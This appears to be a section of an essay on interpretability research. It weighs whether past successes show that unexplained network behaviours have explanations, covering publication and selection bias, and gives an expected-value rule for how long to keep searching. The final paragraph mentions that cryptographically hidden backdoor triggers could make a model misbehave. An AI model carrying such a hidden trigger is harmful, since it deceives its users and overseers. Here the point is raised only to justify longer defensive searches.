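### Whether past success is evidence

ARC is confident that explanations exist largely because people have found them in the past. Christiano gives the example of a simulation in which billiard balls gather on one side of the table when we expected them to spread out evenly. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it from the dynamics. As with Leibniz's inductive argument for the PSR, it is hard to see what could count against this argument, because a still-unexplained case may just need more time.

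Successful explanations are also more likely to be published than failed attempts. Suppose that 50 of 100 unexplained behaviours have an explanation, and that researchers find 40 of these explanations. They publish all 40 successes but only 5 of the 60 failures. Someone who reads the literature will see explanations for 40 of 45 behaviours, or 89%, although only half of the original 100 had one.

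The cases researchers have studied in neural networks aren't a random sample. Nanda's team chose modular addition partly because a small network could learn it, and Wang's team noticed attention head 10.7 because it had a strong effect on a simple task. Such choices favour components that are easy to explain. Mathematics and physics may also be poor guides to neural networks, because much of their success concerns systems with short descriptions. Christiano accepts that machine learning looks different, as nobody can yet deduce from a language model's weights how often it will solve simple maths problems. He attributes this to the greater complexity of networks, but whether complexity is the only difference is disputed.

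There is also a bias in the other direction. Researchers have studied most residues for only a few years, so many of those still unexplained may be so only because they are recent. A fairer test would be to pick a few hundred components at random, agree beforehand on what counts as an explanation, and report every result after a fixed time.

### What each mistake costs

Researchers who mistake a gap for a brute fact will stop looking for an explanation that exists, and others may stop too. If Wang's team had done this with head 10.7, McDougall's team might never have studied it on ordinary text. Researchers who mistake a brute fact for a gap may waste months looking for an explanation. They may also invent one, since someone who thinks long enough about a meaningless pattern can usually find a story that fits it. That is worse than wasting time, because other people could then rely on the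 invented explanation.

A team can weigh these costs without knowing which kind of residue it has. Let p be the probability that an explanation exists, q the probability of finding it in one more search if it does, V the value of the explanation and K the cost of the search. Another search is worthwhile if

p × q × V > K.

Each failed search lowers the probability p that an explanation exists. Suppose p starts at 80%, the chance q that a search finds an explanation if there is one stays at 50%, and each search takes six months. By Bayes' rule, p falls to 67% after one failure, 50% after two and 33% after three. If an explanation would be worth 30 months of work, a third search has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5 months, more than the six it takes. A fourth would be worth only five, so the team should stop after three. That doesn't justify calling what remains unexplained a brute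 fact, because there is still a one in three chance that an explanation exists.

Failed searches are also much weaker evidence if the tools are poor. If each search has a 5% chance of success, three failures lower p only from 80% to 77%. But on the same figures, even the first search would have an expected value of 1.2 months, so the team shouldn't start until it has better tools, however confident it is that there is something to find.

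High stakes can justify a longer search. Dunbar and Aaronson note that, in the worst case, someone could use cryptography to disguise how a model works. The same techniques can hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes the model misbehave. The resulting residue would have a reason known to whoever planted the backdoor, but other researchers might never find it. If ruling out such a trigger were worth 300 months of work instead of 30, the team with a 50% chance per search should make seven attempts before stopping.
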